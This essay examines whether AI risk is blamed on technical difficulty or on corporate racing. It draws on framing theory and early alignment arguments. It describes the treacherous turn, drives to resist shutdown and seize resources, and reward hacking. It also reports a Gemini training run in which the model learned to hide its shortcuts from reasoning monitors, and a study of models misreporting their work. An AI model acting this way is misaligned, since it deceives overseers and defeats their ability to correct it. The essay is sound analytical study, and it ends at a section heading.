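# Who or what is blamed for AI risk: technical difficulty or corporate racing

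## What is a diagnostic frame, and why does it matter whom it blames?

Since the 2000s, researchers and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence could bring about a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. They have given two main accounts of the cause, and each fits in a sentence:

- Nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.
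- AI companies are racing each other to build such systems, and they neglect safety in order to win.

Both sentences can be true, and advocates often combine them, as the signers of the March 2023 open letter did when they asked AI labs to pause. If the trouble is that nobody knows how to make AI safe, the culprit is an unsolved scientific problem, and the engineers working on it are the people most likely to prevent harm. Blaming the race instead puts the fault on the companies, which employ many of the same engineers.

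A *diagnostic frame* is an account, given by people who want change, of what a problem is and who or what causes it. The *difficulty diagnosis* is the claim that AI is dangerous because nobody can yet make a powerful system reliably pursue intended goals. The *racing diagnosis* is the claim that AI is dangerous because developers compete to be first and cut back on safety to win.

The racing diagnosis comes in two versions. In the *recklessness version*, named companies or their leaders are at fault for choices they could have made differently. In the *competitive-pressure version*, the situation is at fault, because a company that slows down alone loses to the companies that don't, so even careful managers end up hurrying. The dispute over whether Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, slows the race or speeds it up is largely a dispute between these two versions.

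*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. A *frontier lab* is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### What a diagnosis does for a movement

The term "frame" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it for a scheme of interpretation that lets people make sense of events and name them. Students of social movements adopted the idea in the 1980s because activists promote such interpretations to win supporters and bystanders and to discourage opponents. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide this work into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a solution and a plan for reaching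 it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. A campaigner does all three by arguing that the labs are racing, that governments should agree on limits, and that readers should call their representatives this week.

Different speakers do these jobs in different proportions. For *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2023) collected 1.85 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 movements concerned with guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights. They labeled 6,000 by hand and used those to train software that labeled the rest. Movement organizations wrote far more about remedies and calls to action than journalists or ordinary users did. Diagnosis was more common in replies and quote tweets than in original posts, which suggests that people argue with each other over blame more than they announce it.

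Diagnosis matters for policy because, as Benford and Snow report, settling on a cause tends to limit the solutions that seem "reasonable". They add that this is still an empirical question and that only some research supports it. In the case of AI, someone who thinks alignment is an unsolved problem would see research funding as sensible and a fine for one company as beside the point, while someone who thinks the companies are reckless would favor the fine and see the research grant as a subsidy to the offenders. Some remedies fit both diagnoses. A halt to the training of larger models would give researchers more time and also stop the race, so a person's support for a halt doesn't show which diagnosis they hold.

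Movements often quarrel over causes. Benford studied the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, in which peace groups agreed about the threat but fought bitterly over its main source. Some blamed a general moral decline, some runaway technology, some the defense industry or capitalism, some an outdated international order, and some the United States, the Soviet Union or both. The list for AI risk is shorter, but the difficulty diagnosis roughly corresponds to blaming runaway technology, and the racing diagnosis to blaming the defense industry. Movements can survive such splits. Benford and Snow describe how the American movement against the death penalty separated into abolitionists, who wanted to end capital punishment, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. The two wings disagreed about what to do, but they kept dealing with each other and recognized that they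 needed each other.

### Four kinds of causal story

Sociologists who study framing ask who gets the blame. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted stories of how a problem arose by whether someone acted on purpose and whether someone wanted the result. These two questions give four categories. Most of the examples below come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter section in an open textbook of public administration. Italics show where the AI diagnoses fit.

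| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | **Mechanical cause:** a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out someone else's will. An official applies a rule to the letter. | **Accidental cause:** nature, fate or luck. Floods, fires, some illness. |
| **Purposeful action** | **Intentional cause:** someone knowingly does harm. Cigarette makers go on selling after they receive evidence of the danger. *Recklessness version of the racing diagnosis.* | **Inadvertent cause:** a deliberate act has a side effect. A school law meant to close achievement gaps crowds out art and history. *Difficulty diagnosis. Competitive-pressure version of the racing diagnosis.* |

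The difficulty diagnosis belongs with the inadvertent causes, because engineers build AI systems on purpose and don't want a disaster, but don't understand well enough what they are making. It is close to an accidental cause, though. The more an advocate emphasizes how hard the problem is, the more the predicted disaster resembles an earthquake and the less attention the builders get.

The difficulty diagnosis doesn't fit neatly in the mechanical box of Stone's table, although it is about machines. In the table, a mechanical cause produces the result somebody wanted, but according to the difficulty diagnosis, nobody can get a powerful AI system to do that dependably. Stone's own later wording does cover things that people have "designed, programmed, or trained", and *Developing Causal Stories* puts equipment faults in the mechanical box. Its example is the false missile alert that Hawaii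 sent out in 2018. Human error set off the alert, and officials blamed a flaw in the system for the slow correction.

The competitive-pressure version is inadvertent for another reason. Each company means to stay in business, and the danger is a by-product of all of them trying to. A chief executive who says "we have no choice" is claiming to fit the mechanical category, like an official who merely applies a rule. The plea does not quite work, because the official carries out a legislature's will, while no one ordered the companies to race.

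The recklessness version is the hardest to classify, but it counts as a story about intentional causes if its advocates can show that company leaders knew about the danger. Hardly anyone believes the leaders want a catastrophe, so on a strict reading their conduct is careless, which is a kind of inadvertence. But the textbook's examples of intentional causes are cigarette makers and companies that chose profit over pollution control, and they didn't want people to fall ill either. They knew about the harm and continued. Advocates of the recklessness version describe AI companies the same way, so they have a strong reason to collect the leaders' own warnings about the technology as evidence of what they knew.

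On this placement, the sharpest difference in blame is between the two versions of the racing diagnosis, competitive pressure and recklessness. The competitive-pressure version is closer to the difficulty diagnosis than to the recklessness version in how it assigns fault.

The type of cause blamed for a problem can also change while the problem stays the same. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, traces a shift from accidental to inadvertent to intentional causes of measles. Soon after the vaccine arrived, journalists treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without foreseeing the effect. In the last phase they wrote about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. The study also gives reason not to link blame too closely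 to remedy. Stone had associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional ones with conservatives, so the coverage moved toward the conservative kind of story. Over the same years, vaccination policy moved in the liberal direction, with a larger federal role and wider local powers to require vaccination.

### Why anger needs a target

In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson explains why the choice of culprit affects whether people act. He argues that the frames that support collective action have three components: a sense of injustice, a sense that "we" can change things, and an identity that sets this "we" against some "they". The sense of injustice is a "hot cognition", a judgment with anger in it, and it requires people who had motives and are partly responsible for the harm. Without an adversary, the target tends to remain an abstraction like hunger or disease.

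*Constructing Social Protest* (Gamson, 1995) argues that selfish acts by identifiable people make good targets for blame, while bad luck and nature do not. People may think a misfortune is unfair, but if nobody caused it, they have nobody to be angry with. The actors can be corporations or government agencies, and they need not be malicious, since greed or indifference is enough. Other people's past decisions and wider forces may limit their choices, as long as they still play some part in causing or continuing the harm.

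Other research supports this, though not conclusively. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, research in attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain conduct, has found that blaming individuals usually produces anger, while blaming structures is more likely to produce sympathy. *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action* compares the Russian minorities of Kyrgyzstan and Latvia. It argues that Russians in Kyrgyzstan pressed their grievances amicably because, unlike Russians in Latvia, they had no concrete source of blame. The two countries differ in many ways, and the article offers blame as only part of the explanation.

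Gamson's argument implies that the difficulty diagnosis will produce worry but little anger. *One Health in the public mind* sets out a template used by policy scholars who study narratives, in which a villain causes a problem and a victim suffers as a result. An advocate of the difficulty diagnosis has no human to name as the villain. The advocate might name the AI system itself, but nobody can shame it or vote it out of office. The diagnosis could also easily make people feel powerless, because it describes a problem that experts have failed to solve. Benford and Snow report that disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and kept going by appealing to duty.

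Nuclear power, one of the four issues in *Talking Politics*, is the nearest precedent for a danger that technical experts claim special knowledge of. Gamson found very little sense of injustice in media coverage of it. Gamson and colleagues had chosen the issue partly because of the experts' claim, but later decided that its technical quality was their own construction. Gamson concluded that whether an issue is technical depends on how people frame it. The same is true of alignment. A speaker who goes from saying "Nobody knows how to control these systems" to saying "They are building systems that they know they cannot control" keeps the technical claim but adds a culprit, and so moves from the difficulty diagnosis to the recklessness version.

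The recklessness version is predicted to provoke anger, and probably to attract press attention too. Gamson stresses that news is storytelling, and stories need characters with motives, so reporters tend to focus on people where a social scientist would focus on structures. This creates problems for the movement. If the public comes to see the problem as one bad company, its anger may fade once the chief executive resigns, even though the other companies are still racing. Advocates also can't count on reporters to pick the villain they have in mind. In coverage of the declining American steel industry, journalists offered the Japanese and the campaigners who had won costly safety rules as targets, but passed over the steel companies' own decisions to disinvest. Reporters covering an AI race could likewise blame a foreign rival.

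The competitive-pressure version could either provoke anger or defuse it. Gamson's culprits may act under constraint, so an advocate can accept that caution puts companies at a competitive disadvantage and still be angry at those that, for example, lobby against rules that would bind them all equally. But if the blame falls only on "the race", anger has no target, and Gamson observes that this is why people who want to discourage protest do well to blame "the system". A company under criticism therefore has a motive to prefer the competitive-pressure version, though that isn't evidence that the version is false. Some people who hear about competitive pressure may still conclude that executives are reckless, because people habitually underrate circumstances and overrate character when they explain what others do. Gamson advised movements to keep both the actors and the wider forces in view,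 with targets concrete enough for anger and powerful enough to affect those forces.

Benford and Snow found little support for the claim that every collective action frame includes injustice, and they point to religious and self-help movements that may do without it. They found injustice frames in almost all movements for political or economic change, a category that includes campaigns about AI. But anger is only one of several routes to influence. For example, a few scientists can persuade a minister in conversation without making the minister angry with anybody.

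### How to tell that an audience has adopted a diagnosis

*Uptake* means that an outside audience, such as journalists or a government, both names the cause as its own view and acts on it. A newspaper that quotes a campaigner on the AI race has only reported an opinion. It has taken up the diagnosis if its reporters write in their own voice that competition is making AI unsafe, and then investigate what the companies cut. A legislator who merely uses the word "race" in a speech, perhaps to urge the country to win it, has not taken up the diagnosis.

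People may blame one party for a problem and act against another, so knowing whom they blame doesn't always tell us whom they will protest against. Benford and Snow cite a survey of Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles, yet were angry with their own country's government or with politics as a whole.

It is also easy to credit a frame's uptake to the wrong cause. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997), Benford, who had helped to found this line of research, complained that it had never shown that frames affect mobilization. Researchers tended to start with a successful movement, look back at what its activists had said, and infer that their framing had caused the success. They seldom studied cases in which similar framing failed. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that later work has found an association between effective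 framing and both protest turnout and movement success, but this doesn't establish which caused which.

If campaigners blame AI companies for racing and a legislature then passes a law that binds those companies, the legislators may have accepted that diagnosis, or they may have thought the danger purely technical and regulated companies because they are easy to identify and fine. The reasons legislators gave at the time are better evidence than the text of the law. So are cases where advocates pressed a diagnosis just as hard and nobody took it up.

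## Why did the first accounts blame the difficulty of specifying goals?

When researchers first worked out in detail how AI might cause a catastrophe, no frontier lab existed and nobody had a dangerous system to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit, wrote in a draft book chapter that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. So the early writers reasoned about capable machines in general, and concluded that even well-meaning builders could easily fail to give such a machine the goal they intended. A few early papers dealt with arms races, but the main argument didn't depend on anyone rushing.

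### Two ways to fail with good intentions

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) sorts the possible mistakes into two kinds. In a *philosophical failure*, the system does what its makers planned, but they planned the wrong thing. In a *technical failure*, the code runs as written but doesn't do what its makers expected.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to put a favorite political system into practice. He chose communism because many of its first supporters were idealists who had no Soviet Union to learn from. Support for a political system combines a prediction (people will be happier and work fewer hours) with a value judgment (that would be good). A capable AI whose goal was that outcome could correct the prediction as evidence came in, but an AI whose goal was the political system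 itself would have no way to reconsider whether the system was the right means.

To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky retold a story about the US Army, which he warned may be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then sorted the other half without an error. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Holding back half the photographs for testing was sensible, but it didn't reveal the error because those photographs had the same flaw as the training set.

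Yudkowsky saw the same danger in a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested teaching simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network to define its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

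Most people respond that such an intelligent machine would surely know that nobody meant that. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't read over the programmers' code and return it if it looks wrong, because "the code is the AI". Programmers could try to write a rule that makes the system do what they mean, but they could get that rule wrong too. If the rule told the system to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code, a powerful enough system might alter their brains until they were satisfied.

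### Why a harmless goal is not enough

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a system with a modest goal could be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in conference proceedings the next year, claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Suppose that it can foresee the effects of its actions, including changes to its own program. The argument then goes as follows:

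1. A better algorithm would win more games from then on, so the robot will tend to improve itself.
2. A change to its goal would cost it wins for the rest of its existence, so it will tend to protect the goal from alteration.
3. A robot that someone has switched off wins no games, so it will tend to resist being switched off.
4. Matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, so it will tend to acquire them, and nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts the harm to whoever had them before.

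Omohundro also gave a reason to expect such systems to pursue their goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without being better off by their own standards. Other people can exploit such preferences by offering a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Evolution and markets remove only the inconsistencies that some rival is already exploiting, but a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove as many as its resources allowed. As it removed more of them, it would come closer to acting as if it maximized a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

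The argument's weak point is its assumption that a system has a stable goal about the outside world and plans far ahead to achieve it. A program can play excellent chess without such a goal or such planning. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions, such as systems with odd goals that refer to themselves. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system that gained from it would try to get around any barrier. He proposed designing systems carefully, with human values built in from the start.

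The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so nobody should count on a very intelligent machine becoming kind. Bostrom also gave a more general form of Omohundro's argument, that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. If both claims are right, a machine with a bad goal won't correct it just by being intelligent, and even a harmless-looking goal doesn't make a machine safe.

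*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a page by the charity evaluator GiveWell, includes two of the standard illustrations. In one, an AI meant to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the people who wanted the answer. In the other, an AI managing a factory tries to maximize the number of paperclips and converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. GiveWell thought these exact events unlikely but took them to show a general way in which an advanced system with a limited goal could go wrong. Bostrom calls one form of the problem *perverse instantiation*, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an AI told to make people smile could paralyze their faces into a grin.

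### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, stated the problem in terms that apply to any optimizing program, without the fantastic powers that make all these stories easy to dismiss. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. Russell compared this outcome, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", to the old tales of the genie and King Midas.

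For example, a program that runs a factory might have 10 units of effort to split between output and upkeep, with an objective that counts only output. Each unit spent on upkeep is one fewer for output, which lowers the score by one. The best split is therefore 10 for output and zero for upkeep, even though the objective doesn't penalize upkeep directly.

Suppose the factory's value to its owner is output multiplied by upkeep, since a neglected factory breaks down and one that makes nothing earns nothing. The owner would then want an even split, worth 5 × 5 = 25. Suppose also that the program starts from that split and can move only a limited number of units.

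| Units the program can move | Output | Upkeep | Score on the objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The weakest working version raises the score by a fifth, and the owner loses only 4% of the value, so it looks like a success. The objective is the same in every row, and only the program's power to act on it changes. An owner who watched only the score would see it improve steadily even as the outcome became ruinous.

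If a rule requires at least 3 units of upkeep, the program splits the 10 units into 7 and 3, worth 21, which is tolerable. But if worker safety also needs some of those units and nobody has written a rule for it, safety gets none. People can probably list most of what matters in a factory, but the early writers doubted that anyone could do so for a system that acts on the whole world.

Russell qualified his claim with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that the claim isn't obviously true when the system only has to keep its variables at ordinary values. A factory program that must produce 5 units and gains nothing from a sixth has no reason to take the other 5 away from upkeep. But if the program must also make sure that output never strays from 5, it has a reason to take them as a reserve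 against accidents.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, brought the discussion down to machines that engineers could already build or soon would. Its running example is a cleaning robot, and it describes five ways in which the robot could cause an accident through poor design:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and its objective covers only the dirt (*negative side effects*).
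- It covers a mess, or switches off its own camera, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess (*reward hacking*).
- It throws away something valuable, because its owner can't check every decision (*scalable oversight*).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet while it is learning (*safe exploration*).
- It applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (*distributional shift*).

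"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. Its example of a side effect is a robot that knocks over a vase because its goal doesn't mention the vase. Stuart Russell had described the same problem more generally, warning that a system will often set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The last problem, distributional shift, is illustrated by the story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to recognize the weather in the photos instead. Researchers could run experiments on all five problems without first settling whether superintelligence was possible.

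### Why good behavior in a weak system proves little

The early texts gave several reasons why an engineer might not catch a wrong goal by building a weak version first and watching it. In the factory table, the harm at low power is too small to notice. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak AI may be able to make people smile only by doing useful work for them, so it acts the same whether its goal is human happiness or the sight of smiles. The two goals lead to different actions only when the AI has other ways of producing smiles, and by then it may be too strong for anyone to correct.

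Bostrom's version, the *treacherous turn*, is more worrying because the system's understanding makes the test useless. An AI that understands its position can work out that its makers will shut it down or retrain it if it misbehaves. By Omohundro's argument, it then has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its goal is. Its good behavior is no evidence of a good goal, since a system with a bad one would behave the same way.

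Yudkowsky also thought that an AI could go from weak to strong suddenly, because an AI that improves its own design gets better at making the next improvement. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Whether a nuclear reaction grows or fades depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction averaging 0.9994 shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its original size, while one averaging 1.0006 grows about four hundredfold. The physicists added material slowly and evenly, but the reaction went from fading to growing at the 57th layer.

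The analogy shows that steady work can produce a sudden result, but it gives no reason to think AI has such a threshold. So far companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, which gives them more chances to notice mistakes than a single leap would. But the factory example and the treacherous turn require only that a system eventually becomes strong enough, whether gradually or in a leap.

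This is why the argument made careful people seem about as dangerous as careless ones. Care removes the errors that tests can reveal, but the errors at issue here stay hidden until the system is powerful. A careful team runs the tests that a careless team skips, but the system passes and both teams release it. The careful team may even be more confident because of its test results.

### Whom the early texts held responsible

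Yudkowsky wrote that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, nor even unusually stupid". He had AI researchers in mind, and he faulted them for thinking they understood something they didn't. In the draft, he contrasted them with civil engineers, who can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose designs they can analyze and then add a margin of safety. He feared that AI researchers would pile up algorithms that worked without knowing why the whole thing worked, and would still expect the result to be friendly. In his view, ignorance alone was not deadly if researchers recognized it, because those who knew the problem was unsolved could decline to switch the machine on.

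Yudkowsky had made the mistake himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled that he once thought of the future as indestructible. Even after he began considering how to make an AI friendly, he didn't emotionally believe that the attempt could fail, much as a teenager who won't wear a seat belt doesn't really believe in car crashes. Concern for safety didn't prevent overconfidence, since even its leading critic had been overconfident while already working on the problem.

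The first accounts blamed the difficulty of specifying goals, so their remedy was research. Yudkowsky et al. (2010) summed up the Singularity Institute's work as "research, education, and conferences". In 2013 the organization was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a discussion that October, describes a plan to gather people who could map the theoretical problems still to be solved and to raise money for the work. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Nothing in this plan suggested that MIRI would later call for a ban.

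Yudkowsky gave law a small role in his 2008 chapter. He suggested that legislation could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or penalize those whose systems did damage. He expected such laws to help only if someone already knew how to build a safe AI and a single failure could not destroy everything. Without both conditions, a law that most people obeyed would not be enough. He also thought it would be far easier to raise a hundred million dollars for research than to bring about global political change.

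People inside the industry could also easily accept an explanation that blamed ignorance. Most of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked at Google or OpenAI, and they could describe how AI systems cause accidents without accusing their employers of anything. Two of them, Amodei and Olah, later helped found Anthropic.

### Hibbard's objection

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) rejected the draft chapter's use of his proposal and concluded that Yudkowsky preferred drama to truth. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. He also found the smiley-face story contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Hibbard wrote that even simple networks could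 learn the difference, and that face recognition software was already picking out individuals in surveillance video.

Hibbard was right that a system powerful enough to be dangerous would not be confused about what a human face is. Recognizing one is no longer a hard problem. But his 2001 design taught the goal to simple machines first and then fixed it in place in more intelligent ones. Anything the later machine learned about faces would improve its knowledge of the world without changing its goal. It could know that a molecular smiley face isn't a person and still count it as a success. Bostrom later made the same point, that an AI may understand what its programmers meant but still have the goal they wrote.

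Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, which would not accept smiley faces. That seems a fair defense against this particular example. Yudkowsky replied that a neural network the size of a galaxy, trained on the Army's photographs, would have made the same mistake as the small one. The labels fit "tank" and "cloudy" equally well, and more computing power can't find a distinction that the labels don't contain.

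Even a machine that recognized smiles more accurately could not rely on them as a sign of happiness, because drugs or fear can also make people smile. By then Hibbard had moved to a 2004 design in which the machine would learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement. Yudkowsky responded by imagining molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Each time Hibbard improved the stand-in for human happiness, Yudkowsky could think of a way for a machine to satisfy it without making people happy.

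But this shows only that a bad outcome fits the training data, and many harmless outcomes fit it too. Showing that training would produce the bad one required training a capable system and examining what it had learned, which neither man could do.

### From writing goals down to knowing what training instils

Developers have since removed much of the original problem. The factory owner no longer has to express good maintenance as a formula. The owner can tell a model in plain English to raise output without letting the machines fall apart, and the model will interpret that to include oiling them. Hibbard's optimism has held up better than the smiley-face scenario on the narrow question of whether a machine could interpret ordinary words as people mean them.

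But a model can understand an instruction without being disposed to carry it out as intended, and that disposition comes from training. Developers first train a model to predict a huge quantity of text, then to imitate examples of good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some results and penalizes others. The scoring system is an objective that somebody had to write, so Russell's problem returns there. No line of code in the finished model specifies its goal, so developers have to infer from its behavior what the training has taught it.

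Even specialists with full access to a model can be wrong about which part of its training made it safe. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traced most of the safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models to the text prediction and imitation stages, not to reinforcement learning. The team had expected a different result, and it cautioned that the finding might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

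Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported a case in which training taught a model something nobody intended. Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to earn a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. This is reward hacking, as in the cleaning robot example. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The penalty was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by not mentioning them.

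According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

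A rough calculation shows how misleading the first figure was. It assumes that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their telltale features did, which may not be exactly right. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the reasoning mentioned about 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 left out. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth.

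A comparison by Google supports blaming the penalty. In a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run was modest in scale, and Google did not release the model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a discussion thread that quotes the passage, adds that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. The effect could therefore be weaker elsewhere.

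This was a technical failure in Yudkowsky's terms, because the penalty worked exactly as the engineers had set it up but trained the model to do something other than what they wanted. In Russell's terms, the objective covered what the model wrote about shortcuts but left out whether it took them. The people responsible were also trying to make the model safer, and the mistake damaged the evidence they would have used to find it. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

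None of this shows that the model had a hidden plan, as an AI making Bostrom's treacherous turn would. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases in which models misreported their own work. The reasoning beforehand often showed no intent to deceive, only a remark that it was time to summarize what had been done. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Both behaviors could come from a general tendency to produce whatever looks like success. The study also raises the possibility that some developers put less priority on preventing them.

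The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for shortcuts and found very large differences between developers. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French news report on the results, gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate on one test doesn't prove that a model has the right goals, especially when some models learn to hide their shortcuts. But if one company can nearly eliminate visible shortcuts, another company's rate of 62.8% is hard to attribute entirely to an unsolved scientific problem.

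## Was competition already part of the early diagnosis?

Concern about racing predates the large AI companies and is nearly as old as concern about AI's goals. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, took up competition three years after Yudkowsky's draft chapter. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow time to make it safe. Others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, and some cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far that comparison held.

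### States as the racers

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the argument in an extended abstract for a book of essays. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky did. He and Stuart Armstrong imagined governments racing toward an *intelligence explosion*, a process of rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky also thought possible. After the first American atomic test in 1945, the Soviet Union took four years to test its own bomb, Britain seven, France 15 and China 19. In an intelligence explosion, a lag of a few months could matter more than those lags of years, because the leader might advance through many generations of technology in that time and then safely disarm its rivals. A government that believed this would have reason to pursue even very dangerous research.

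Shulman and Armstrong thought developers could very probably avoid a catastrophe if they had "abundant time and centralized careful efforts". They could drop an approach that looked risky and take a safer one. An arms race "might not permit such caution". Each racer would take more risk than was good for the group, because the winner would keep most of the benefit while an accident would threaten everyone.

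They also described how speed would reduce safety. More computing power lets AI systems think faster or run in more copies, but people can then no longer follow in any detail what the systems are doing. The states most likely to take the lead would be those that underrated the danger or didn't much care about it.

This was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky's view, in which care offered little protection. It is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same abstract, where Shulman and Armstrong accept the possibility that Bostrom later called the treacherous turn. Developers can drop a dangerous approach only if it looks dangerous. Extra time helps if researchers use it to find better ways to detect danger, which the abstract largely takes for granted.

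An early essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, gives one reason to focus on governments even though companies were already doing AI research. It argues that powerful militaries were unlikely to leave the work in private hands, and expects the US military to confiscate the project "from Google or Goldman Sachs" at some point. But in a comment under Shulman and Armstrong's abstract, a reader asked whether a "corporate arms race" also deserved consideration, and joked that IBM, nicknamed Big Blue, might destroy humanity.

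Shulman and Armstrong discussed treaties because they were considering a race between states; treaties would not suit a race between companies. They thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. But inspectors would have a harder job, since AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

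### A few pages of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book discussed racing only briefly. *Superintelligence 28*, a guide for an online reading group, places the "race dynamic" around pages 247 and 248, within a roughly nine-page discussion of collaboration in the second-to-last chapter. The announcement of the *Superintelligence reading group* set a pace of about half a chapter a week, so members who kept up reached this section after half a year.

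Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to success and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. He thought collaboration would slow progress, let projects share ideas about safety, and spread the benefits more fairly. He thought it should start early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most.

The guide adds, as a correction, that if precautions had only drawbacks, no project would take any, even without rivals. But the winner has to live with the machine it builds, so a project may accept a lower chance of winning to make that machine safer. Competition would then reduce precautions without eliminating them. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this situation formally.

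The policy researcher Miles Brundage brought companies into the discussion when he replied to Bostrom in the same guide in March 2015. He wrote that arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and that AI was already in one. But he doubted that safety always slows development. Customers might reward careful companies, and an AI system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful.

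### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

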